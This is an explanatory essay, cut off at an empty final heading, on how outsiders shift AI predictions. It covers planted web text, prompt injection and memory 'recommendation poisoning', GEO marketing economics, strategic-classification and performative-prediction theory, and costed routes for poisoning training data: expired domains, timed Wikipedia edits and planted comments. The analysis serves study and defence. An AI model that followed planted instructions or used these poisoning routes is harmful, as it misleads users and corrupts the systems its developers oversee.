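# Why outsiders try to influence what AI systems predict, and what cheap influence does to reliability

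## How outsiders' text reaches an AI system's predictions

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish, and many products that use them search the web before answering. An outside actor, meaning a person or organisation that neither builds nor runs an AI system, can therefore change the system's output by changing what it learns from or what it receives with a question. Manipulation is an outside actor's attempt to move a prediction in its own favour, whether or not the prediction becomes less accurate. The usual method is planted text, which is text published to change a system's output.

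Early in 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and blamed it on blue light from screens. Her team published two posts about it on Medium and two papers on a server for work that hasn't been peer reviewed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT gave users an opinion on whether their symptoms matched it.

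In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she had expected some filter to stop the papers and had made little effort to publicize them. The preprints also got past human readers. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited them in an article in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted it. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation gave the condition more credibility in the chatbots' answers.

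### What a learned predictor is

A predictor is any system that outputs probabilities or answers learned from data, such as a program that estimates tomorrow's chance of rain from past weather. A language model is also a predictor. Its developers split text into tokens, which are pieces of about a word or less, and adjust the model's numerical weights so that it gives a high probability to whichever token comes next. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all the tokens in the training text, where θ stands for the weights and x_t for the token at position t. An assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer users' questions, often after a web search.

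*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the training data to the view through a camera. The camera is the whole chain from events in the world to what people write online, and then through scraping and filtering to the training tokens. The model learns to predict what this camera shows, which may not be true. The paper allows that a language model might instead be a loose collection of heuristics. The difference hardly matters to an outside actor, because text changes the output either way. The theoretical extreme is the universal prior, Solomonoff's rule for prediction, which considers every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight.

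On this view, a prompt is a condition, and the model outputs what would probably follow if that text had appeared. An assistant's answer therefore comes from a distribution p_θ(answer | question, documents, memory), where θ is the model's parameters, the documents are pages the assistant has just fetched, and the memory is notes about the user. Outsiders can try to shift θ by getting text into training, or they can change the documents or the notes. They can also change the event being predicted without altering any text.

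### From a web page to a trained model

Training text comes largely from crawls, in which a program follows links and copies the pages it finds. Many developers use the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied public pages since 2007. Its crawl of 2 to 18 June 2026 collected 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, and 479 million of the page addresses were new to the archive, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Anyone who owns a public site, or has an account on a site for user-generated content such as a forum, wiki or self-publishing platform, can put text where a crawl may copy it.

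Twenty publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out of the archive by April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Their withdrawal leaves a larger share of the archive to everyone else. Marketers, by contrast, want their content included. Common Crawl offers a free guide to staying visible "in the crawl that trains them" for search marketers and practitioners of generative engine optimization (GEO), who write and place web content so that assistants cite or repeat it.

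Removing a page from the archive is hard. Skrenta (2025), the foundation's executive director, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that the foundation cannot edit its published files without breaking them. When it accepts a removal request, it filters the page's address out of later crawls and its public search tools, but developers who downloaded the older files still have the page.

Developers discard most of the web text they download. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a starting pool of 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases spanning mid-2013 to late 2024. Simple rules, including one that targets sentences with many capitalised words, cut 76 percent of that pool, and a filter for English cut another 2.5 percent. Filters on web addresses accounted for only 0.9 percent. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a comparable sequence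 for another model: a blocklist of malicious domains, a language classifier, checks on quality and repetition, a classifier for sensitive content, and two further filters built from existing language models. These filters mostly check form, language, origin and safety, so a tidy page that makes a false claim can pass them all. Preprints with methods sections are among the tidiest text on the web.

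The other main step described in *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) is deduplication, the removal of redundant or duplicate items. A common tool for this, MinHash, estimates how many short word sequences two documents share, so developers can drop near-copies. An outsider therefore gains little by pasting one article onto a thousand sites, but a thousand different wordings of the same claim may survive. Outsiders have no access to the filters and can only write text that is likely to pass. The developer can change a filter at any time, but the change affects only models it trains afterwards.

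Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which the developer fits the weights to the filtered text. Outsiders don't send text to the model during this phase, and the effect of any text already in the pool depends on how much other text covers the same subject. So many pages discuss conjunctivitis that four more would make no difference. For the invented name bixonimania, the team's four texts were at first nearly all there was to learn from. A question with so few reliable pages that a few planted ones dominate is called a data void. Osmanovic Thunström's own tests fit this pattern. When she described only symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out.

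A model keeps what it picks up in pre-training for as long as it stays in use. The same material can also return in later models, because developers reuse old crawls. *Olmo 3*, for example, uses crawls going back to 2013. Engineers cannot look up a false claim in the weights and delete it. They can remove the pages and train again, which is expensive, or train the answer away afterwards and hope to catch every phrasing of the question. The outside actor has to wait for its text to reach a model. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* appeared in April 2026 with crawl data up to October 2025, and the last crawl in *Olmo 3* is about a year older than the report itself.

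Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant. Staff and contractors write example answers, raters compare outputs, and the developer adjusts the weights toward the preferred ones. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether "predictor" is still the best description of a model after training on human ratings. Outsiders have the least access at this stage. They can influence the model through their ratings and conversations, if the developer trains on them, and through contributions to public datasets the developer uses. The effect can last for the life of the model version. Outsiders' text should be easier to remove than in pre-training because the developer has far less data to search, but the developer still has to train the model again.

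### Retrieval and stored memory

In retrieval, a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Anyone whose page ranks well enough for the assistant's search to return it can get text to the model this way, and the effect can appear within days. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC journalist Thomas Germain recounts publishing one article about hot-dog-eating technology reporters on his own little-visited website. AI answers soon repeated the article's invented claims.

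The dates of the bixonimania answers also suggest that the earliest ones came from search, although training may have contributed to later ones. Osmanovic Thunström designed her test to show how text passes through Common Crawl into training, but the chatbots were repeating the claim within weeks of the first posts, and developers need months to turn a crawl into a model.

A change made through retrieval lasts as long as the page stays online and keeps its search rank, and the search company can undo it without changing the model. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* found that Germain's claim disappeared from both Google's and ChatGPT's answers after his test became known. That correction followed heavy publicity, which most planted pages never get.

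Retrieved text can also contain instructions. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in a page, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. Common Crawl examined 584,107 files named llms.txt, which site owners write for language models, and found prompt injections in a few.

A successful injection lasts longer if it enters an assistant's stored memory. Some assistants keep notes on a user's preferences and add them to later conversations. Users create these notes by chatting, but outsiders can also try to add them through a page or link. The Verge Today's *Google ai search spam policy* (2026) describes "recommendation poisoning", in which a site supplies instructions to remember it as an authoritative source. If this works, the note affects that user's answers until somebody deletes it. A user who knows about the note can easily delete it, and the damage is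 limited to one account.

### Changing the event or the measurement

Hubinger and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work by Christiano and others on what predictors reveal. A predictor forecasts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens that makes the footage look as if the diamond were still there. The forecast "the camera will show a diamond" is correct whether or not the diamond has been stolen, because the predictor is forecasting the footage. Anyone who can reach the camera can therefore influence the prediction without writing any text.

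The same holds for any predictor that developers score against a record. Suppose a city trains one to forecast the readings of an air-quality station. A factory owner who runs a purifier beside the inlet lowers the readings, and a good predictor learns to forecast the lower numbers. An owner who shuts the factory on measurement days changes the air itself, at least on those days. In both cases the predictions remain accurate by the city's own scoring, which is why the definition of manipulation does not require a loss of accuracy. Few people can influence predictions this way, since it takes physical or institutional access. A false reading misleads for as long as it stays in the record. The city can correct it if it learns of the purifier, but it cannot change what happened on the days the factory closed.

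### Poisoning, false beliefs and ordinary persuasion

Data poisoning is putting material into training data to change what the trained model does. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because testers do not know the trigger. A planted false belief is easier to find because it has no trigger, and the model repeats the false claim to anyone who raises the subject, as the chatbots did with bixonimania. Such a belief can also arise through retrieval, without poisoned training data.

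Ordinary publishing can have the same effect on a model even when no one intends it. A doctor who writes a persuasive article for patients may shift an assistant's answers without having thought about assistants. A supplement maker could commission the same article, word for word, to get its product recommended. Only the supplement maker is manipulating the model, but any filter that works from the text alone must treat the two articles alike. The two cases differ in who paid, what they wanted and how many other pages they placed, none of which has to appear on the page.

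Search companies have dealt with this problem for years, and their rules rely on the purpose of the content. Google defines scaled content abuse as generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users. On 15 May 2026, the company clarified that its existing spam rules also cover AI-generated answers in its search, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Sites that break these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

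Two of Google's worked examples show how much the judgement depends on context. Both involve articles that exist partly to sell things. Google would probably act against an unsigned article in a business publication that links to a marketplace for CBD oils and duplicates the marketplace's own text. It would probably leave alone a freelancer's signed cooking articles for a news site, which contain affiliate links to shops but are written under the site's editorial oversight. Reviewers look at authorship, presentation, quality and whether the content is duplicated elsewhere, and Google notes that no single factor is necessary or sufficient.

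Some text is clearly meant for machines, such as white letters on a white background or a prompt injection. Labels of origin help less than one might hope, because to a model, a label is only more data. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a web address attached to a training document is one more observation that somebody could have faked.

### How many people use assistants

Outside actors have reason to try to influence AI assistants because so many people now ask them questions. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, and over 100 million people paid for it on consumer and business plans, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI disclosures compiled in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过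 1 亿* (2026).

Google reported a billion monthly users for the Gemini app in August 2026, Meta claimed over a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025, and Perplexity, an AI search company, reported more than 100 million in April 2026. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which collects these figures, warns against comparing monthly counts with ChatGPT's weekly one. All the figures come from the companies, and none measures how often users act on an answer.

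More than 40 million people use ChatGPT for health information, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, which gives some idea of the stakes. Assistants have also begun to act on what they find. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, browse websites for users and, for some subscribers in the United States, pay for purchases once the user confirms. A seller's planted page can now lead directly to a sale if such an agent retrieves it.

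## When it pays to influence a prediction

An outside actor has a financial reason to plant text when it expects to gain more than it spends:

expected gain = r·N·d·v − c − q·F

Here r is the chance that the text reaches the predictor, N is the number of answers it could affect, and d is the change in the probability of the favoured answer. Each changed answer is worth v to the actor, who spends c on writing and placing the text. The actor has a probability q of being caught, and would then lose F.

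A hypothetical phone case company can plant a page for $500. The page has an even chance of reaching an assistant (r = 0.5) that will answer 200,000 relevant questions. If it does, the assistant will be 5 percentage points more likely to recommend the company, and each changed answer is worth $0.60. The company can expect 5,000 changed answers worth $3,000, for a profit of $2,500. If there is also a 10 percent risk of a $30,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $3,000, so the company can expect to lose $500 and should not plant the page. It would break even at a risk of one in twelve. With no penalty, a shift of about 0.83 percentage points would be enough to cover the cost of the page.

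The formula assumes that the actor cares only about the average outcome. A small company that could not survive a $30,000 loss might refuse even if the risk were much lower.

### What a changed answer is worth

Most changed answers earn nothing, because the user reads the recommendation and doesn't buy. The $0.60 could stand for a 2 percent chance of a sale that brings in $30 of profit. Advertising gives a rough comparison. Everything-PR's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), an article from a public-relations trade site, describes a study in which a paid visit from ChatGPT earned shops $0.89 and one from Google Search earned them $2.45. If one changed answer in ten led to a visit worth $0.89, v would be about nine cents, and the phone-case company would lose about $55 even without a penalty.

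Marketers cite more favourable figures. Mediasat's *Маркетинг в 2026* (2026), which urges businesses to invest in GEO, cites a Similarweb finding that ChatGPT users in some American industries visited a recommended brand's site 2.5 times as often as a direct competitor's. It also cites Shopify data in which visits from AI systems that began on a product page led to purchases 49 percent more often than similar visits from ordinary search. Neither figure isolates the effect of the recommendation, since assistants may recommend brands that users already favour and would have visited anyway.

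Influencing predictions can pay with a much smaller audience when the product is expensive. Many clients of Evan Bailyn's marketing firm, First Page Sage, are obscure makers of specialised products such as industrial fittings and hot tubs, according to a Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint. Suppose 2,000 people ask about hot tubs, and a planted page has a 50% chance of getting through. If it does, it raises one maker's chance of being recommended by 20 percentage points. If one changed answer in a hundred leads to a sale with $1,500 of profit, the expected gain before costs is $3,000, the same as for the phone cases. A large shift is also more plausible for an obscure product, because such a product is closer to a data void.

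Influencing an answer to an investor may be worth even more. Listed companies, their public-relations firms and GEO vendors now meet before earnings releases to shape what AI systems tell investors, according to an industry executive cited by Caixin Global (2026). The vendors charge roughly 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) a quarter and guarantee that 80 to 90 percent of investors who ask about the earnings will see the tailored version, though that figure is a sales claim.

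### Why a shared model raises the stakes

A manufacturer that wants shop assistants to recommend its product has to win them over one at a time, so its costs rise with the number of assistants. A web page planted to influence a chatbot's answer costs the same whether 200 or 200,000 people ask the question. If questions about phone cases grew twelvefold, as ChatGPT's weekly users did in about three years, a page that once brought in $3,000 would bring in $36,000 for the same $500.

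A model's mistakes can also spread further than one person's bad advice. A shop assistant who takes a bribe misleads only that shop's customers, while assistants elsewhere still give their own opinions. People who consult the same model get answers from the same weights, and often from the same few pages. They may also check fewer alternatives. Mediasat cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which users clicked an ordinary Google result on 8 percent of searches with an AI summary and 15 percent of those without one.

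Maksim Valetsky, who owns the Russian company Mr. Doors, doubts that anyone can exploit this. He points out in Kommersant's *SEO трансформируется в GEO* that a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so it may name one brand today and a competitor tomorrow. Single answers are therefore unpredictable, but d is a change in probability, so a five-percentage-point rise still produces about 10,000 extra recommendations across 200,000 answers.

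### What influence costs and who can afford it

According to *GEO Services Cost* (Moraru, 2026), agencies charge $10,000 to more than $50,000 a month for GEO, and tools that track a brand's appearances in AI answers cost from $29 to more than $1,000. Prices start lower in Russia. Vasily Zharkov, who founded an agency there, told Kommersant that the cheapest service he had seen cost about 40,000 roubles (a few hundred dollars) a month. His own agency starts at 300,000 roubles and charges large brands millions.

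Crude methods cost less. For a consumer-rights programme in March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider use software bought openly on a shopping platform to promote a fictional smartwatch. The insider needed only hours to produce its specifications and fake reviews, according to China Media Project (2026).

When influence gets cheaper, it becomes worthwhile for actors who previously had too little to gain. An actor's stake is r·N·d·v. If the number of actors with a stake above s falls as 1/s, and 100 actors have more than $10,000 at stake, then 10,000 have more than $100. Cutting the cost of influence from $10,000 to $100 would therefore multiply the number of willing actors by 100. The factor would be 10 if the number fell as 1/√s, and 1,000 if it fell as 1/s^1.5. The new actors would all have small stakes, so few of them would be worth an investigator's time.

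Penalties limit this growth. With an expected penalty of $3,000, the same fall in cost lowers the total from $13,000 to $3,100, and the number of willing actors grows only about fourfold. Once text is nearly free, the expected penalty is almost the only deterrent, and its size depends on what the actor has to lose. An established shop would lose a lot if Google demoted its site for spam, but someone who registered an anonymous site last week can abandon it. The risk of getting caught may also be rising in China, where GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* treats the CCTV broadcast as a sign of new attention from regulators.

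Investors expect the market to grow. Profound, a New York company founded in 2024, sells software that shows brands how AI systems describe them and helps them change those descriptions. In September 2026 it raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.8 billion, nearly double its value in February (Stanciuc, 2026). Profound claimed more than 700 corporate customers in February, including Walmart and Target (Profound, 2026). By September it claimed more than 1,000 and said its revenue had tripled in six months, according to Inc. Russia.

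These sums measure interest in AI answers more than manipulation. Much GEO work consists of publishing accurate specifications, current prices and case studies, which buyers would also want. But the same budget can pay for invented reviews, and an outsider cannot tell from the total how much was spent on each.

### Strategic classification

The gain formula treats the predictor as fixed, but a developer can respond to manipulation. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this contest as a game and opens with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to select pupils. Parents who learn of the rule can then improve their child's chances by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

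The game has two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a classifier f, a rule that gives each input x a label of +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. Contestant sees the rule and may change x to Δ(x), at a cost k(x, Δ(x)) that both players know. If h(x) is the correct label for the original input, the payoffs are:

Jury: Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

Contestant: E[f(Δ(x)) − k(x, Δ(x))]

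Jury wants to label the original inputs correctly, and Contestant wants acceptance at low cost. Contestant gains 2 when a rejected input becomes accepted, so it changes a rejected input only if the change costs less than 2. The gain formula gives the same rule for an actor that is certain to succeed and faces no penalty.

Jury can respond by raising the standard. Suppose that children from homes with more than 100 books deserve places, and that each extra book costs a family 0.04 in the units of the game. A family will buy up to 49 books, since 50 would cost 2, the full value of a place. If the school requires 150 books, it admits exactly the children it wanted. But a deserving family with 101 books then has to buy 49 it doesn't need.

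This defence becomes fragile when manipulation is cheap. If books cost 10 percent less than the school believes, families that started with 95 to 100 books also get in, which is a small error. If books cost a hundredth as much, the school has to demand 5,100 of them, and the same 10 percent misjudgement lets in every family, including those that started with none.

Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each state has its own cost however a person reached it. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation can be computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method classified more accurately than a standard one, even when spammers gamed the system only slightly and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

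In this literature, gaming means gaining an unintended advantage, not necessarily by dishonest methods. Buying books that go unread is gaming because the child learns nothing from them. Hiring a tutor might improve the child's work, but the game does not account for improvement. It scores Jury against the original input, so nothing Contestant does can change the correct label.

A web page can mix useful information with manipulation. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) discusses a rewritten product page for earbuds that gives more prominence to their eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and weight. The original page supports all three facts, so emphasising them helps buyers. The rewrite also uses phrases such as "industry-leading", which the original does not support. In the paper's model, each page has a level of quality and a level of manipulation, and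 the platform chooses how heavily to penalise manipulation. If better pages also tend to be more manipulated, the penalty pushes useful pages down too. When the correlation between quality and manipulation is high enough, the platform does best by not penalising manipulation at all.

Several assumptions of the original game fail for language models. Outsiders usually have no published rule to respond to, so they have to learn by trial and error. Neither side knows how much money or effort it takes to shift an answer. A loan applicant changes only their own file, whereas a planted page can change the answers strangers receive. If the page enters training data, it also changes the predictor itself. The game also assumes there is a correct label, and "Which hot tub is best?" may not have one.

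Some assumptions are doubtful even when applied to people. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that under separable costs, for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other must be free in at least one direction. This would mean that, of two students with different strengths, at least one could match the other for free, which is implausible. The paper also drops the assumption that everybody wants the same label. This suits assistants better, because each seller wants a different name in the answer.

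### Performative prediction

Predictions can also change the events they describe. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after somebody deploys a model with parameters θ. With ℓ(Z; θ) as the model's loss, or error, on a data point Z, a stable point is a model θ* that satisfies

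θ* = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)} ℓ(Z; θ)

If the developer deploys θ*, collects the data that follow and retrains on them, they get θ* back, because θ* is already the best fit to the data it helped to produce.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. If μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and X = 1, a model with θ = 0.2 forecasts 70 percent, but its forecast raises the true chance to 75 percent. Repeated retraining moves θ to 0.25, then to 0.2625, and eventually to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. At that point the forecast and the true chance are both about 77 percent.

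The stable model is accurate but does not have the lowest possible squared error. Squared error is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4, where the model forecasts 90 percent and the true chance is 80 percent. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces squared error by more than the exaggeration adds.

When a model's predictions affect the outcomes it is later trained on, retraining may never settle on a stable prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the care cuts the risk from 90 percent to 20 percent. A prediction of 90 percent triggers the care, and most of these patients then survive. After the model is retrained on those results, it predicts a low risk, so the patients lose the extra care and their risk returns to 90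 percent.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β times the size of any change in the parameters or data. It must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least γ. Finally, a change in the model must shift the data by at most ε times the size of that change, with ε < γ/β. If any of these conditions is not met, retraining may not converge.

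Strategic classification is a special case in which the data shift because people respond to the rule. In their credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues let loan applicants alter features such as the number of credit lines they hold. A change of size x lowers an applicant's utility by x²/(2ε), so a larger ε makes manipulation easier and applicants change their features more. Once ε reaches γ/β, the guarantee of convergence no longer applies.

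Convergence doesn't ensure a good result either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs an example where the only stable point has the greatest possible error once the model's effect on the data is included. When ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining reliably leads to that worst model.

The theory fits language models only loosely. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the model's weights, which is not true of language models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this difficulty by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but the web changes for many reasons besides the model, and manipulators learn from experience. Training data also reflect many earlier models and a long period before assistants existed, and retrieval can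 change an answer without retraining.

Even a stable point would be only limited reassurance. If sellers respond to a model by filling the web with praise for their products, a model that predicts this praise accurately may be stable and have a low loss, but its users would still get bad advice.

### Motives

Sales are the best-documented motive. According to Mint, Bailyn's firm promotes a client by placing what it calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, typically ones that other clients own. Repeating on various company blogs that a hot-tub maker's product is the "highest-rated for sciatica" can be enough to get ChatGPT to repeat the claim. But Bailyn could not help another client that wanted ChatGPT to stop describing it as based in China, because major news outlets had already reported its origins.

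A company may also gain by damaging a rival. Search marketers have long known a version of this called negative SEO, in which someone points spam links at a competitor's site in the hope that a search engine will demote it. Public examples of attacks involving AI assistants are harder to find than examples of promotion, because agencies advertise their promotional work while a company that attacks a competitor has good reason to keep quiet. Attacks are more profitable in markets with few sellers, because an attacker with only one rival wins most of the customers that rival loses, while one of ten sellers pays the whole cost and shares the gain with eight others.

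Political actors may accept a financial loss to win votes, legitimacy or support for a war. The Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin material in many languages, is a prominent example. For a government, v has no market price, and even a large campaign costs little compared with its budget.

Protesters may want an AI system to become worse in general. An article from The Conversation, reposted on SoylentNews, describes Glaze and Nightshade, two tools artists can use to alter images to disrupt training on them. It compares data poisoning with older sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. It also warns that people who poison data may face criminal penalties under American or British computer-misuse laws, although their legal position is unclear.

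Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, has the broader stated aim of damaging machine intelligence systems, which its website calls a threat to the human species (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code containing errors. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies. Whether the project has any effect depends on how many sites join and how easily developers can filter out the code.

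Some of this activity is closer to a prank. A Reddit group about data poisoning has attracted 46,000 followers since January 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article describes how coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. People who do this for fun don't need to make money from it, so the low value of a single false answer doesn't deter them.

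Other writers publish so that future models will absorb their views. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued for this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describing writing as a way of voting on what future models will be like. One author can expect only a tiny d, but the text may affect many answers across several models. Influencing models this way also takes almost no extra effort for someone who would have written the essay anyway. The practice counts as manipulation under the definition used here, though it may leave the model better informed.

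### Why reluctant companies join

Suppose two hot-tub makers share customers worth $10,000 a month in profit, and a GEO campaign costs $1,000. If neither runs one, each makes $5,000. If only one does, it takes 70 percent of the customers and makes $6,000 after paying for the campaign, while the other makes $3,000. If both do, they split the market evenly and make $4,000 each. Each company earns more by running a campaign whatever the other does, but when both run one, each makes $1,000 less than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

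A company that dislikes the practice may refuse to start a campaign but still join once a rival starts one. For example, a maker might value staying out at $500 and have a workshop that can serve at most 60 percent of the customers. After subtracting that $500, starting a campaign alone would leave it with $4,500, so it prefers its present $5,000. Once its rival starts, staying out would leave it with $3,000, while joining would leave it with $3,500 after the same subtraction, so it joins.

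Sellers of GEO appeal to this fear. The subtitle of Mediasat's article warns readers that AI is recommending their competitor for free while they pay for sales leads. James Cadwallader, Profound's chief executive, argues in the company's February announcement that brands need their own AI agents because consumers will use agents to compare and buy products.

Companies are budgeting for GEO without knowing whether the campaigns work. In a survey of 205 marketing managers and executives at American organisations, 55 percent had set aside money for it, according to Digiday's *Marketers shift growing shares of search spending to GEO*. Matt Allfrey, who heads search optimisation for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the agency PMG, says in the same article that the return is unclear but that he finds businesses willing to pay in order to learn. Valetsky, by contrast, told Kommersant that agencies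 charge one or two million roubles a month for ordinary search optimisation and publicity under a new name, and that chatbots provide no figures clients could use to check the results.

Low prices weaken Valetsky's case for staying out. In the hot-tub example without the workshop limit or the dislike of GEO, a campaign that works brings in an extra $2,000 before costs, whether or not the rival runs one. A company should buy a $1,000 campaign only if it thinks the campaign has at least a 50 percent chance of working. For a $100 campaign, a 5 percent chance is enough, so even a manager who largely agrees with Valetsky might pay.

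## What it costs to poison training data

An outsider who wants to change a model through its training data has to get material into a dataset, and has to get in enough of it to change what the trained model does. Most early research on data poisoning dealt only with the second requirement and assumed that the attacker had already met the first.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimate the cost of poisoning training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some owners have let their domain names lapse, and anyone who buys one of those domains can choose what later users of the dataset download from it.

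Carlini and colleagues priced the lapsed domains in ten datasets, starting with those that held the most images per dollar. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. This works out to roughly 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. Older lists were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05 percent of LAION-400M, which dates from 2021, but at least 0.61 percent of FaceScrub, a set of face photographs from 2014. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and by the day of its release, 0.1 percent of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost under $1,000 in total.

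The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images, without sending any. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. To find out whether such a small share would matter, they altered a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60 percent of attempts. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable, worked more than 90 percent of the time.

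Their other method requires good timing but no purchase. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots of the encyclopedia rather than the live site. Wikipedia took these snapshots twice a month, copying articles in a predictable order. If a false sentence is on a page when it is copied, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon deletes it from the live page. From public records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could get changes into 6.5 percent of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 percent and the highest figure was 25.3 percent. They edited nothing themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on the rate of editing would keep attackers from coming close to these totals.

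The maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most widely used downloading tool. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A user who requires an exact match therefore loses 1.8 million images, many of which may only have been resized. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that it could include moderators' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem.

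The $60 figure therefore reflects domain prices and download habits in 2023. Nobody seems to have actually bought domains to poison training data. When the researchers searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, they found one, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements.

### Comments on other people's pages

Neither method covers much of the text that language models learn from. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the training corpus for *Olmo 3*, while Common Crawl supplies 97 percent. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore examined comment sections as a route into ordinary web pages.

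They posted no comments on live sites. Instead they took copies of pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the tools that the makers of Dolma 3 used. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

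= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number comes from a scan of 181,857 pages. The last combines rules about length and repetition, which 28.8 percent of the pages passed, with language and quality checks, each of which removed more than half of the remaining pages. An actor who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of these have no comment section, so the actor would post about 6,000 comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and think automated commenting could handle that many.

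This estimate leaves out some obstacles, since the 3.4 percent includes sites that require an account, and a moderator may delete a comment before the crawler arrives. But planting comments had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with natural comments passed 7.2 percent of the time and pages with planted ones 5.5 percent, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

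The same calculation ruled out buying advertisements as a way to poison a text corpus. Advertisements put an outsider's words on thousands of pages, but those words do not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

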